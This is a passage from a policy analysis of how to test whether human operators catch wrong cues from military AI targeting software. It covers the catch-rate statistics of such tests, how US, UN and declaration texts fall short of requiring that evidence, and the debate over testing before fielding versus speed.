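Examiners can shorten the test by adding wrong cues. If they mix 60 wrong cues with 540 right ones, the test takes 30 hours instead of 300. But the PPV in the test is then 0.9, so crews who will work at a PPV of 0.99 see errors ten times as often in the test as they will in real use.

The test can then greatly overstate the catch rate, even if the crew is perfectly rational. If wrongly approving a cue and wrongly vetoing one are equally bad, the ideal operator with a d' of 1.5 catches 24% of errors at the first PPV and 1% at the second. Real people usually adjust less than the ideal operator, which would narrow the gap, but they also lose concentration when errors are rare, which would widen it.

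Telling the crew that the PPV is 0.99 would not help for long. At that PPV, the first 60 cues would contain six or more errors by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 tests, so an operator who noticed six would stop believing the examiners.

One remedy is to use many operators and show each of them only one wrong cue. Sixty operators could each review 100 cues, with the wrong one late in the session. The total is still 300 hours, but each operator works for only five, and the errors are as rare as in the field. This also tests how people respond to a first wrong cue after a long run of correct ones.

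Testers could also spread the planted errors over months of routine exercises. One extra wrong cue in every 100 lowers the PPV only from 0.99 to about 0.98, where the ideal operator in the equal-cost example would catch 3% of errors instead of 1%. Airports already do something similar by adding simulated explosives to screeners' X-ray images. Planting false targets during a real battle would be far riskier, because the software would have to block the weapon whenever someone approved one, and operators would have less time for real cues.

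Examiners could also combine a short test with a log of refusals from the field. Suppose an operator has a d' of 1.5 in the test and refuses 2% of cues in the field, where the PPV is 0.99. The standard model then gives a catch rate of about 27%. If fatigue has lowered the operator's d' to 0.5 in the field, the same refusal rate implies a catch rate of only 6%. The log doesn't show how accurately the operator refuses cues, so this method depends on the assumption that skill in the test carries over to the field.

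If none of these is practical, the examiners can run the test at several PPVs, such as 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. If the catch rate falls as errors become rarer, it will probably be lower still at 0.99, so the force should treat its test results as an upper limit.

### What the rules ask of the person

Four texts are relevant to whether anyone must run such a test: the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, a set of provisions approved by a US Senate committee in 2026, a draft from the United Nations (UN) talks on autonomous weapons, and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

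| | Does it require a person to be present? | Does it require training? | Does it require evidence that the person catches errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Not for every engagement | Yes | No catch rate |
| Senate provisions and the bill behind them | Someone must be able to supervise and intervene, with exceptions | Yes | A demonstration that people can exercise judgement, but no catch rate |
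| UN draft, passage on automation bias | Not in this passage | Not specifically | Measures against automation bias, but no set test |
| Political Declaration, passage on training | Not in this passage | Yes | No |

Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Officials could read it to mean either careful review of every target or a commander's decision to switch the weapon on. The White House's 2026 order to review and update the directive gives the Pentagon a chance to define the phrase more clearly.

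The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to define the phrase in its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026. The draft would require that people be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

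The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A wrong cue that a person refuses is arguably a near miss. If crews reported every refusal and investigators checked a random sample of both refused and approved cues, the military could begin to estimate both rates from real operations.

The US Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, comes closest to requiring a test of the veto. Much of the committee's text follows it. Before the military fields a system, a senior official would have to verify that its displays, procedures and training "have been demonstrated to allow" people to exercise appropriate judgement. But it is easier to show that a crew can exercise judgement than to show how often it does so correctly. A crew could have a clear display, a working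 refusal button and a training certificate, and still approve 99 out of 100 wrong cues.

The bill sorts weapons into two levels of human judgement, according to how much danger their failure would pose to people. The definitions don't specify what a person has to do at either level. AI capabilities that are not themselves weapons, which would seem to include Maven, have separate levels based on risks to data, privacy and the mission. These levels do not mention civilians, although one of their stated purposes is to reduce civilian harm.

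Each verification would last three years and cover similar versions of the same system. The bill also calls for monitoring and new tests when a system changes. But an update that improves the software can also lead the crew to catch a smaller share of its errors. The software would then do better in its new test, and only a new test of the crew would reveal the decline.

The bill exempts supervised weapons that engage equipment, such as missiles, to stop urgent or massed attacks, a description that fits a Patriot battery. It also exempts a weapon that nobody continuously monitors, if the secretary of defence finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objects within 30 days. This second exemption is reasonable in principle, since a veto may add little to a very reliable machine. But a fair comparison needs an estimate of how many errors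 the supervisors catch, and the bill doesn't require one.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the committee's draft would essentially ban AI from applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The proposed ban therefore relies on the same phrase that is unclear in the directive.

The provisions stalled for reasons that had little to do with AI. The committee approved the defence bill by 18 votes to 9 (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*). The bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has one section on policy for autonomous weapons and another on human oversight of the use of force. In July, Senate Democrats blocked it over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*,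 2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). That version separately orders updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons. On 23 July, senators withdrew the motion to take up the committee's bill (BillTrack50, 2026). In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust AI rules in the defence bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

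The UN draft of May 2025, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, directs states to take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". To detect it, a state would have to measure how often people approve cues that the evidence contradicts, which would take something like the test described above. But a state could choose to mitigate the bias instead, and might claim to have done so by giving operators a lecture. The talks were due to reach a conference of the treaty's members in late 2026, where governments could still change or drop the wording.

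The Political Declaration, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, is not legally binding. It urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. A ministry can easily record attendance, but that doesn't show whether anyone became better at recognising wrong cues. In the experiments described earlier, warnings and disclosures mostly changed how readily people refused.

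A rule against automation bias also has a different aim from a rule about catching errors. When cues are very reliable, even an unbiased operator may approve nearly all the wrong ones. A government that wants operators to catch more of these errors has to specify a catch rate and the rate of wrongful vetoes it will accept.

### Proof before fielding, or speed

Shoker and Dorsey argue that states should have to prove, before deployment, that they can use these systems within the law. They think the test should cover the whole arrangement of the model, its data and displays, the operators, the chain of command and the pace of work. They object that AI companies mostly test models in static conditions, which reveal little about how people under stress respond to a model's answers. They also want independent overseers with the power to audit how people and machines work together.

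Critics say the Pentagon measured the wrong thing when it reported that AI tools for protecting civilians had cut the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97% in an Army exercise. At that rate, an hour's work would take less than two minutes, but the figure doesn't show whether staff caught more errors or fewer. The centre that helped develop the tools shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025.

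Military leaders who oppose delay think waiting is itself dangerous. In Vincent's *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (2026), a spokesperson for the US counter-drone task force says the task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" when the threat moves fast. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has described safety and legal practices as "operational risks", according to Shoker and Dorsey. He also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027. According to a November memo on the plan, he can delegate his existing authority if Congress passes no legislation (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

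Speed has also greatly reduced the number of staff needed. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to perform about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. An officer who has seen that improvement may reasonably fear that a long approval process would leave soldiers with slower and worse tools.

The delay from a test depends on its size. A test with 60 planted errors and a PPV of 0.9 would take ten operators three hours each, although collecting recordings with known answers would take longer. Most programmes could accept that delay. The military objection to delay is stronger against a 300-hour test repeated after every software update, and strongest for counter-drone weapons, because soldiers may die while waiting for them. It is much weaker for software that recommends strikes on buildings, because the military can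 usually keep using its existing methods until the test is finished. Even a ten-hour test with 20 wrong cues could expose a crew that approves nearly everything.
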